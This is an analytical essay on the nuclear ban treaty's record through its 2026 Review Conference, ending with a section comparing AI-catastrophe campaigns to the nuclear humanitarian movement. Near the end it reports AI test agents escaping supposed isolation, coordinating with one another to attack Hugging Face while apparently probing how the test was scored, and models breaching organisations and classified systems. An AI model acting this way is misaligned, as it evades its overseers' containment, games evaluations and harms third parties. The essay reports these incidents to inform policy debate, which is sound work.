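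Critics of the treaty could say that observing never mattered, since allies gave it up as soon as it became inconvenient. Supporters could answer that governments would not have worried about it if it carried no political meaning. Both may be right. Observing let governments satisfy voters and coalition partners who favoured disarmament at little political risk, and the war raised that risk.

The Monitor's findings on the allies' conduct are more discouraging for the ban. All 33 umbrella states broke the rule against assistance and encouragement in 2025, by the Monitor's reading of it. Some only endorsed nuclear doctrines, while others took part in planning, supplied aircraft for strike exercises or hosted weapons. Many have increased their involvement since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The war outweighed any pressure the treaty put on these governments.

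A US ally can still join the TPNW, however. The Philippines, which has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951, joined in 2021. Its 1987 constitution had already committed it to freedom from nuclear weapons on its territory. The Monitor does not classify it as an umbrella state, because its defence policy doesn't rely on American nuclear weapons. The Philippines therefore did not have to give up nuclear protection to join, as Japan or Poland would.

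### "Inadmissible"

Supporters also claim that the treaty has changed how other governments talk. In June 2022, at their first meeting in Vienna, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. That November in Bali, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared that the "use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". They repeated this in New Delhi the following year.

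The sequence fits the claim, but a simpler explanation is that Russia had been making nuclear threats since February and its partners disliked them. Less than two weeks before the Bali summit, Xi Jinping told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in Beijing that the world should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. China opposes the TPNW and has for decades promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it did not need to get the idea from the treaty's members. The General Assembly had also already paired "threat" and "use" in the question it put to the International Court of Justice in the 1990s.

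The treaty's members may still have helped by being the first large group of states to condemn the threats collectively, in words that did not single out Russia. Diplomats who drafted the Bali text could say whether they consulted the Vienna declaration. Without their account, the G20 statement shows that the members' view was widely shared, but not that the members had spread it.

Governments can also adopt humanitarian language without changing their policies. In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, three of whom command nuclear weapons, visited the museum in Hiroshima and met a survivor. In their statement on disarmament, they recalled the suffering of 1945 and also said that nuclear weapons, while they exist, should deter aggression and prevent war. The leaders evidently saw no contradiction between these positions, and believers in deterrence would agree.

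Even a clear rule against nuclear threats leaves room for dispute about what a threat is. The Monitor found aggressive rhetoric from some nuclear-armed states in 2025 but nothing that amounted to a threat under the treaty. Its standard must be fairly strict, because under a looser one deterrence itself would count as a threat.

### The first Review Conference

Members met at the UN in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review the treaty's first five years, with South Africa's ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, presiding. Representatives of more than 100 states, including observers, attended, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam propone prioridades de acción para impulsar la prohibición de armas nucleares*. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported that the outcome would serve as a plan for the next five years.

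The NPT's review conference had failed for the third time in a row a few months earlier. Mabhongo opened by saying that nobody could credibly claim states would keep nuclear weapons forever without using them, on purpose or by accident. This is Beatrice Fihn's argument that deterrence must fail one day. It has the same weakness, that the risk might fall over time, but the governments he was addressing already agreed with him.

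Most of the practical work concerned the action plan of 50 items that members had adopted in Vienna in 2022. Kawasaki's preview describes what they had to review:

- **Membership:** how to persuade more states to join.
- **Verification:** which body would check that a nuclear-armed state had destroyed its weapons, and with what technology.
- **Victims:** the trust fund, and ways to find out what affected people need.
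- **Gender:** guidelines, still in preparation, for assistance that takes account of sex and age. Radiation appears to cause more cancer in women and girls than in men and boys who receive the same dose.
- **Science:** a new mandate and new members for the treaty's scientific advisory group.

*人類は今、瀬戸際* (洞口, 2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, which supports the treaty, says that many speakers in the general debate called for more members and criticised deterrence. Laos wanted members to involve parliamentarians, businesses and young people in recruiting new states. Vietnam proposed regular talks within regions, especially with countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones. It is sensible to recruit countries in these zones, because they have already given up nuclear weapons and could join without changing their defence policy. However, their joining would increase membership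 without bringing the treaty closer to changing the policy of the states it is meant to influence.

The most specific proposal for an umbrella state came from a South Korean non-governmental group, Solidarity for Peace and Reunification of Korea (SPARK). SPARK said that American nuclear protection made war on the peninsula more likely, and it also harshly criticised North Korea's arsenal. It proposed a peace treaty, an end to the nuclear umbrella and a nuclear-weapon-free zone in north-east Asia. Such a zone would at least address the South Korean fear of disarming alone, since North Korea would have to disarm too. But North Korea would have to agree, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in the same week that she could not rule out another North Korean nuclear test.

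North Korea was also a delicate subject for the conference. On 3 December the UN's disarmament office did not yet know whether the final document would mention it by name. The treaty's members have usually condemned nuclear threats in general terms, which makes it easier for governments with very different allies to agree. Western critics think this fails to distinguish states that make threats from those that respond to them.

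Japan stayed away, as it had from the three earlier meetings. Asked about this on the opening day, Mabhongo said he hoped Japan would eventually see the need to join (Jiji Press' *核禁条約、初の再検討会議開幕*). On 3 December he urged the umbrella states to recognise that deterrence makes other countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons (Jiji Press' *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership*). He added that disarmament depends on leaders' political will, and cited his own country as proof that it is possible.

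That same day, the General Assembly adopted Japan's annual resolution calling for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, with 148 votes in favour and 23 abstentions, including the United States and France. South Africa voted against it, along with China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Israel (Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*). South Africa, which was presiding over the ban conference, joined four nuclear-armed states in opposing a resolution for abolition. Supporters of the ban have long complained that Japan's resolution asks too little of the nuclear-armed states.

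Australia sent the deputy speaker of its lower house as an observer, according to *核兵器禁止条約の会議でNGOが提案していること* (川崎, 2026). Sending a parliamentarian lets a government show interest without committing its ministers. Australia's Labor Party has supported joining the treaty in principle since 2018, but its government, in office since 2022, has not signed.

Artificial intelligence came up more often than at earlier meetings. Austria, Mexico and ICAN held an event on its use in the systems commanders use to detect an attack and order a launch. VietnamPlus lists this among the concerns that governments and other groups raised in the debate. They worry that software could mistake a harmless signal for an attack, or leave officers less time to question a warning, as Stanislav Petrov questioned a false alarm in 1983.

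Members were due to adopt a political declaration on the last day. The day before, Mabhongo told reporters that it would reaffirm the focus on humanitarian consequences and cover help for test victims, a larger role for scientists in studying the effects of nuclear war, and the growing nuclear risks connected with AI (Bích Hồng, in *Chủ tịch Hội nghị TPNW cảnh báo rủi ro*). He also promised to lobby more states to join, including some that base their security on deterrence. As he described it, the declaration would give members more to study and discuss. Whether people in Kiribati get help sooner depends on the trust fund and how much Austria, Ireland and the treaty's other wealthy members put into it.

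## Arsenals, doctrines and the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 2017

Supporters of the TPNW want to eliminate nuclear weapons, but the number available to the world's armed forces has risen since 2017. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor estimates that, after a long decline, there were 9,272 warheads available for use in 2017, and that the number then grew every year to reach 9,745 at the start of 2026, an increase of about 5%.

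### More usable warheads, fewer in total

The world's total inventory of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than the nuclear-armed states together are adding new ones. The total was 12,187 at the start of 2026, 144 fewer than a year earlier. It includes 2,442 retired warheads that Russia, the United States and France have yet to dismantle. The stock available for use grew by 141 during 2025, so the number of retired warheads must have fallen by about 285. Dismantling is slowing down, and the Monitor expects that the total could soon rise for the first time since 1986.

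| State | Warheads available for use, early 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Growing |
| United States | 3,700 | Stable, with plans to grow |
| China | 620 | Growing |
| France | 290 | Increase announced in March 2026 |
| Britain | 225 | Higher ceiling announced in 2021, no sign yet of an increase |
| India | 190 | Growing |
| Pakistan | 170 | Growing |
| Israel | 90 | Stable |
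| North Korea | 60 | Growing |

China has added roughly 350 warheads since 2017, when the Federation of American Scientists estimated that it had about 270. That increase equals three-quarters of the net rise. China could have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

France's decision to enlarge its arsenal counts more heavily against the theory that a ban makes possession shameful, because France is a democracy with an active ICAN campaign. President Emmanuel Macron announced the increase, the first in decades, in a public speech on 2 March 2026. He also said that France would stop publishing the exact size of its arsenal.

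New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counted by the treaty's own rules, until it expired on 5 February 2026. The president of the UN General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, told the TPNW's Review Conference that strategic arsenals were without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News. This is slightly wrong, because the 1972 agreement on missile numbers expired in 1977 and its successor never entered into force, though Washington and Moscow largely kept to the limits.

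They could do so again, and Russia has proposed that both sides respect the New START limits for another year. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia and China pressed the United States that spring to consider the offer. The United States wanted talks that included China, whose representative replied that his country had "no interest in them".

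### Allies move closer to the weapons

Thirteen of the 33 umbrella states took part in nuclear strike exercises or demonstrations of nuclear capability in 2025, by the Monitor's count. Fifteen provided aircraft or other capabilities to support an ally's nuclear forces. The fifteen include Norway, which hosted the first humanitarian conference, and Sweden, which voted for the ban in 2017. Britain, which already has its own missiles, announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 American aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs and join NATO's nuclear-sharing mission.

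Politicians in several allied countries have also begun to discuss nuclear weapons more openly, although the NPT forbids these countries to acquire any.

- **Germany:** In an April 2025 poll, 34% favoured a German bomb and 49% opposed it. The country's leaders seem more interested in an arrangement with France and Britain.
- **Japan:** Senior lawmakers called repeatedly in 2025 for a debate on nuclear sharing and a review of the policy of not possessing, making or hosting the weapons. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has been evasive about whether she wants to change it.
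- **Poland:** Donald Tusk, the prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look into opportunities related to nuclear weapons.
- **South Korea:** The foreign minister said in February 2025 that nuclear armament was "not off the table", and 76% of the public supported it in a poll that April. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office later that year, said that it would turn the country into a second North Korea, under sanctions and without friends.

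The debates grew as people in these countries came to doubt that the United States would defend them. These debates are far from being weapons programmes. But the TPNW's supporters hoped that umbrella states would begin to distance themselves from nuclear weapons, and most of the movement has been towards them.

### The comparison nobody can make

These facts show that the ban did not bring early disarmament. Few of its supporters had claimed it would, and Beatrice Fihn of ICAN had said disarmament would take decades.

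The same facts do not show that the ban has had no effect. Its effect on arsenals is the difference between the 9,745 usable warheads that exist today and the number that would exist without the treaty, which nobody can observe. If the nuclear-armed states would otherwise have had 10,200, for example, the ban prevented 455.

Comparing the years before and after 2017 does not solve this problem. The usable stockpile was at its lowest in the year governments adopted the treaty and has grown ever since. Timing alone would imply that the ban caused the build-up, which is hard to believe because China was planning hundreds of missile silos for its own reasons. The Monitor, which supports the treaty, names geopolitics as the main cause, citing Russia's war in Ukraine, changes in America's alliances and uncertainty about what China will do with its growing power.

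A somewhat better test is to compare countries where the campaign is strong with countries where it is weak. ICAN has dozens of partner organisations in the United States, France and Britain, and almost none in China and Russia. If campaigning restrains governments, the first three should have expanded their arsenals less than the other two, and so far they have. But China started with a much smaller arsenal than the United States and wanted to catch up, which is enough to explain its growth. Israel's arsenal is also stable, though the campaign there is small. France and the United States now plan to expand their arsenals. New warheads take many years to design and build, so today's stockpiles partly reflect decisions that governments made before the treaty existed.

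Records of those decisions would be more useful than warhead counts. A French or British cabinet paper in which a minister argued for fewer warheads because of the treaty would be evidence that the treaty had an effect, even if the minister lost the argument. The treaty's supporters have not cited one, though such papers usually stay secret for decades.

### How fast the older treaties grew

Supporters also ask for patience. The Monitor compared how quickly states joined the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction in each treaty's first years. The TPNW fell behind all the others about three and a half years after opening for signature. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, it has gained members at roughly the same pace as the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same age, though it started from a lower number.

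This comparison leaves out how many states existed at the time. The NPT had 91 parties by its first review conference in 1975, according to MP-IDSA, when the UN had about 140 members. Roughly two-thirds of the world's states had therefore joined within seven years, compared with 38% for the TPNW after nine years.

It also leaves out which states joined. West Germany and Italy joined the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976. All three could have built a bomb, so by joining they gave up a real option. No comparable state has joined the TPNW. The Monitor counts 155 states whose defence does not depend on nuclear weapons, so the treaty could double its membership without any new member changing its defence policy.

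### Has the ban damaged the NPT?

NATO said in September 2017 that the ban risked undermining the NPT. In 2022 Presidents Biden and Macron called the ban "at odds with the existing nonproliferation and disarmament architecture", in a statement that Williams quotes.

The American arms control specialists Adam Mount and Richard Nephew had given a more specific warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2017, shortly before negotiations began. They worried that a badly designed ban would offer a way around the NPT. A government might leave the NPT, join the new treaty and claim to be a good non-nuclear state while accepting weaker inspections.

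No government has done this. At the end of 2025 only India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan were outside the NPT, and none had joined the 2017 ban treaty. All but one of the ban treaty's 74 parties at that time also belonged to the NPT, the nuclear test ban and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Palestine had not joined the test ban.

Iran is the country most likely to prove Mount and Nephew right. It voted for the ban's text in 2017 but has not signed it, and Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors have not had access to that uranium since. The Monitor says that the TPNW's members would have to address possible compliance problems if Iran wanted to join. Admitting Iran after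 it had left the NPT would seriously damage both treaties.

NATO governments also complain that the ban divides the NPT's members. Their best evidence would be that the last three NPT review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document.

| Conference | What broke it | Who refused | Status of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction | United States, Britain and Canada | No negotiations yet |
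| 2022 | References to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied | Russia | In force for 19 months |
| 2026 | A sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons | The United States insisted on it and Iran rejected it | In force for five years |

In each case, the immediate dispute was not about the ban. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes all three as deadlocks over a single regional issue. The 2022 draft even mentioned the ban treaty, and Russia was the only country that openly blocked the draft.

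The 2026 conference came closest to testing NATO's complaint, because it covered several subjects that divide supporters of the ban from nuclear allies. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) describes how the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, issued a last draft at midnight before the final day. He had removed a paragraph on nuclear sharing and extended deterrence, and moved references to international humanitarian law from the main text to the preamble. Many non-nuclear states saw these changes as the result of pressure from the nuclear-armed ones. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. An earlier draft's call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START was also removed, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail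 after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Supporters of the ban therefore lost most of these arguments, but they did not cause the breakdown. The news agency IPS (2026) reports that the draft kept a few brief references to the TPNW and, for the first time, mentioned the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing. Only the paragraph on Iran was still in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. The United States would not drop its sentence about Iran. Iran would not accept that sentence and also wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet decided not to put the document to the conference, so neither delegation had to block it in public.

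NPT reviews also failed before anyone had proposed this ban. MP-IDSA records failures in 1980, 1990 and 2005, or three of the eight conferences up to 2010. If every conference had the same three-in-eight chance of failing, three failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. (The chance is 13% if 1995 also counts as a failure. The parties extended the treaty that year but could not agree on a review of it.) The recent run of failures is therefore probably not just bad luck. The ban may have made agreement harder, but relations between the United States, Russia and China have also become much worse, and the last two conferences failed because of disputes arising from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the five nuclear-weapon states' reluctance to talk seriously about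 disarmament.

The ban could still have done harm indirectly, because a government that has another disarmament treaty may care less about rescuing the NPT. Elbahtimy noticed widespread indifference to the final draft among the NPT's traditional supporters, and many supporters of a ban had also disliked the 2015 draft. But he attributes the indifference to how weak the text had become, and the nuclear-weapon states did much of the weakening.

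The conduct of the ban treaty's members also suggests that they have not given up on the NPT. After the NPT review failed in May, Ireland complained on behalf of a group that includes Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, all parties to the ban. It said that non-nuclear states had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and that the nuclear-weapon states should have shown more. Vietnam is also a party to the ban. Viet spent four weeks trying to save the NPT review, called a third failure "disastrous", and six months later represented Vietnam at the ban treaty's conference, according to VietnamPlus.

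NATO's charge that the ban undermines the NPT is plausible only in a weak form. The ban gives frustrated governments another place to take their demands, which may make them less willing to settle for a poor NPT text. But it is hard to show either that the ban caused the NPT's decline or that it restrained arsenals, because no one can observe how the years since 2017 would have gone without it.

### When a neighbour is frightening

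The landmine ban is a harder test of whether humanitarian rules hold when states feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all NATO members bordering Russia, gave formal notice of withdrawal from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. After the required six months, the withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025, the first country to do so.

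These governments did not dispute the harm mines do to people. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their troops needed more freedom to choose weapons. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The ministers also promised to follow humanitarian law and protect civilians, so they still felt some need to answer the humanitarian case. Finland had joined the treaty in 2012 and its army had then destroyed about a million mines, but its parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave.

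The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other members objected. The TPNW has a similar rule about withdrawal in wartime, and Ukraine's action suggests that a country fighting for survival might not respect it either.

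About 160 states stayed in the landmine treaty, including Norway, the only NATO country on Russia's land border that did not leave. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision to leave, and that if countries like Norway weakened their commitment, warring parties elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again. Norway had helped create the treaty and took pride in it. But it also had less use for mines than Finland, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

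Supporters of the TPNW can take some comfort from the countries that stayed in the mine ban, and from the fact that no member has left the TPNW. The withdrawals still weaken the case that stigma will eventually persuade nuclear-armed states to disarm. The five countries had accepted the humanitarian argument, joined the mine ban and complied with it for at least twelve years, but they changed their minds within about three years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mines are a useful but minor part of Finland's defence, whereas Pakistan and Israel believe that their survival may depend on nuclear weapons, and neither has yet accepted that it should give them up.

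## Campaigns that present AI catastrophe as harm to people

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. Since 2025, several campaigns have asked governments for binding limits on this risk. Some of their organisers also worked for nuclear disarmament, and they similarly argue that anyone a catastrophe could harm should have a say in preventing it.

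### The race with China

American officials and AI executives who oppose strict limits often argue that China would ignore such limits and build the most powerful systems first. People who favour a humanitarian approach think this argument shapes the AI debate the way deterrence shaped the nuclear debate. If the main question is who is ahead, the experts are people who know about chips, data centres and military uses, most of whom work for AI companies or the American and Chinese governments. People without that expertise, such as a nurse in Nairobi, would then have little to add.

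A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whose losses count. Suppose the American government thinks that slowing down would make China 30 percentage points more likely to win the race, and values avoiding a Chinese victory at 100. The expected benefit of racing is then 30. Suppose racing also makes a catastrophe 2 points more likely, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for the country. The expected loss is 20, so the government races. Costa Rica faces the same added risk but gains little whoever wins, so it would want both countries to slow down. If the American government put the added risk at 4 points, it would slow down too.

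Presenting AI catastrophe as harm to people would bring in experts on that harm, who could contribute without access to a company's models. Doctors could explain how many patients with an engineered infection a city's hospitals could isolate. Relief agencies could describe what they would do for a city that had lost power and water in a cyberattack.

In one respect, the humanitarian case should be easier to make for AI than for nuclear weapons. Supporters of deterrence think the horror of nuclear weapons prevents war, but hardly anyone thinks the danger of losing control of an AI system does. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building such a system. Someone who wants to race to build one therefore has to argue that the risk is small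 or that a rival would be more careless.

Stigma might also be more effective against AI companies than against nuclear arsenals. Governments own the arsenals and can pay contractors whatever they ask. AI companies need investors and customers, and they compete for a limited number of researchers who could earn a good living elsewhere. If building the most powerful systems came to seem disgraceful, some researchers would leave. But the work now brings high pay and prestige.

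### What the campaigns asked for

Four of the main appeals appear in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, and Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). ControlAI's campaign is a fifth. "Superintelligence" here means AI far more capable than humans.

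| Appeal | Backers | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 200 prominent people and 70 organisations at launch | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with enforcement |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Over 2,000 people at launch, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | A ban on developing superintelligence |
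| ControlAI's campaign | Over 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who support binding limits, by Miotti's count | A treaty banning superintelligence |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | A Nobel laureates' assembly of more than 200 participants | A treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Over 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders | American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development |

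By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its website. They included the Chinese AI company Z.ai, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the protest group PauseAI. They could all sign partly because the organisers endorse no particular red line and only give examples, such as a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions.

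In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang, a data scientist who supports the campaign, gives another of its examples, a ban on systems that improve themselves without human authorisation. It is hard to know whether Pachocki would accept that ban. Miotti points out that Sam Altman, the chief executive of Pachocki's company, OpenAI, has called it "a superintelligence research company". The humanitarian statements on nuclear weapons were also easy to sign, but their signatories were serving governments, whereas the AI campaign has former presidents and ministers, who cannot vote at the UN.

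Wang hoped that governments would endorse some red lines at a summit in India early in 2026, discuss them in Geneva later that year and open treaty negotiations by December. They have done much less. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification in September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 9 November several governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a text drawn up in Paris. The companies promised to disclose known risks and plan how to shut down their models. But the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

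Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a "framework for AI risk management" within the next year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He spoke five weeks before the Red Lines deadline, so the campaign will almost certainly miss that deadline. A framework for managing risk could also permit everything the campaigners want to prohibit.

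The Barbados summit showed that smaller countries have interests in AI besides limiting its risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants supported an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. But they also issued a joint appeal for more investment in AI in poorer countries and proposed shared regional pools of processors. Many governments that worry about AI also want more of it, while few of those that voted for the TPNW wanted nuclear weapons of their own.

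ControlAI has a clearer demand, but Miotti mostly defends it on grounds of national security. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home, then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement whose members would use sanctions and export controls against any outsider that tried to build it. He thinks inspectors could check compliance because advanced AI needs huge data centres and chips from a few suppliers. His plan is closer to Cold War arms control than to the Oslo conference. The 150 lawmakers are fewer than one in ten members of the two parliaments, and they support binding limits "up to a ban", so some may not want a treaty like his.

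The Rome Declaration proposes a treaty only on the use of AI in nuclear operations, though newspaper readers could easily take it for a demand to ban dangerous AI. The participants also wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves with no human able to monitor or stop them, but they did not propose a treaty on this. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the proposed treaty is probably the easiest part of the participants' programme.

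In "Pacing the Frontier", AI company staff wrote that they "could be close to automating AI research" and might then lose the ability to understand or control the results. Yet they asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for the slowdown itself. Clarke calls their request vague.

Most of these campaigners rely on the reputations of the people who sign their appeals. They come closest to humanitarian language when they write about duty and dignity. In March 2026 a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government wrote in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) that a government's first responsibility is "to protect its citizens". IPS reports that the Rome participants said governments could not leave AI to military or commercial interests alone. The nuclear conferences focused on the injuries that a catastrophe would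 cause, but neither of these appeals does.

### People who worked on both

The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, had earlier worked with ICAN on the nuclear ban. In the institute's *ICAN Wins Nobel Peace Prize* (2017), its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, called that collaboration "an honor and a pleasure" and said he hoped the prize would help stigmatize the nuclear arms race. The institute also published Toshiki Fujimori's speech at the treaty negotiations, *Testimony by Fujimori Toshiki, Hiroshima Survivor* (2017). Its publication of the speech shows a link between the two movements, but Fujimori was speaking about nuclear weapons, so the speech doesn't show that hibakusha support the AI campaigns.

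Beatrice Fihn, the former head of ICAN, now directs a fund that supports international law, according to UNIDIR's *Beatrice Fihn*. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November 2026 she and Tegmark both criticised the slow progress of talks on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are a different issue from catastrophic AI risk, though many of the same people work on both.

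The closest organisational link is IPPNW, the doctors' federation from which ICAN grew. It was one of two groups that initiated the Rome assembly, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says in its preamble that the world once had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons, and that "we failed". For IPPNW, however, AI is partly a new reason to abolish nuclear weapons, and a doctor can oppose letting software help to launch missiles without having any view on superintelligence.

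These connections have not yet led to an AI version of the Oslo conference, where hospitals, electricity companies and relief agencies would tell governments what they could do after an AI disaster. Such a meeting would cost little, and a single interested government could host it, as Norway did.

### Who could testify

On 16 September 2025, six days before the Red Lines launch, parents testified to a US Senate subcommittee about children who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Matthew Raine's son Adam was 16, and Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14. The Red Lines organisers described such cases in their press release as "only early glimpses of far greater dangers".

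Like the hibakusha, these parents can describe a loss that has already happened. They also have more evidence about its cause than most victims of nuclear tests, because records of the conversations survive. A court could still decide that a company was not responsible, and OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death.

His parents also allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week so that it could release a model the day before a Google event. If they are right, competition between companies contributed to their son's death. The same pressure could lead a company to rush its tests for more dangerous abilities.

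But a company can retrain or switch off a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager, so the chatbot is still under its control. The number of suicides that chatbots have encouraged does not show how likely AI is to kill millions of people at once, because a system that helped someone make a new virus, or prevented engineers from shutting it down, would need quite different abilities.

Some incidents in 2026 came closer to loss of control. In August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on a July attack against Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. OpenAI had been testing about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. It had supposedly isolated them from one another, but they exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models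 had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

These reports show that AI systems can get past limits their developers set and cooperate in doing so. But nobody was physically hurt, and the people best able to describe the events are investigators who have read computer logs. Like the nuclear near misses, the incidents leave room for disagreement, since some people will focus on the agents' escape and others on the engineers' success in containing them. More reports would help, and according to Xinhua, Guterres asked for greater openness about serious incidents and near misses.

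Miotti also quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Mythos, an Anthropic model, broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His statement is strong evidence about what a model can do, but not about whether it would do so without instructions. Rudd is also an American security official, the kind of expert who already dominates the debate.

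The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" know better than outsiders how much AI research their systems can do. Sceptics may reply that the signatories' employers benefit when investors think the technology is powerful, but asking for help to slow down is an unusual way to advertise, and it carries some professional risk for the signatories.

Hibakusha can testify about both the weapon and the mass death it caused, but campaigners on AI have to combine the accounts of several people. Nurses and doctors who worked in intensive care in 2020 could describe what a pandemic does to a hospital that runs out of staff and beds, but biologists would have to explain whether AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely. Opponents will question how the accounts fit together.

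### Linking present harms to future ones

Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, argues that AI risks feel abstract or distant and that people find it hard to connect with them without human stories. The AI safety movement also lacks a well-known leader and a disaster that would bring people together. Cathy Rogers, a researcher with the group, thinks the movement could learn from climate campaigners. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains that these campaigners linked immediate problems such as traffic pollution to the long-term danger, and that groups with very different tactics could agree on slowing the rise in temperature.

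Others fear that a broad movement would end up demanding the wrong things. The researcher Anton Leicht told advocates of such a movement that simplistic or misguided proposals would probably take it over. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works in AI, gave the example of data centres' water use, where the two sides disagree about the basic facts. PauseAI's American branch tries to avoid this problem by welcoming people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions.

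Legislators may also deal only with the harm they have heard about. One case in the Waging Nonviolence article illustrates this, though its author did not intend it to. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The article credits activists who took up his case with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco banned its use by city departments in May 2019, before Williams was arrested in January 2020. Williams did win a settlement in 2024 that stops Detroit police from arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone. The settlement protects others from the same kind of wrongful arrest, but it does little about other uses of AI.

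The parents' campaign has had similar results so far. In October 2025 California passed a law, with Garcia's support, that requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law may save lives, but it won't make an engineered pandemic less likely. Similarly, Congress compensated victims of nuclear testing in the United States, but this didn't reduce the number of warheads.

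Still, concern for children need not displace other concerns. Two weeks before passing the chatbot law, California passed one that requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that law, signed the Red Lines appeal. The two laws had different supporters, so their passage doesn't show that concern about one harm helped the campaign against the other.

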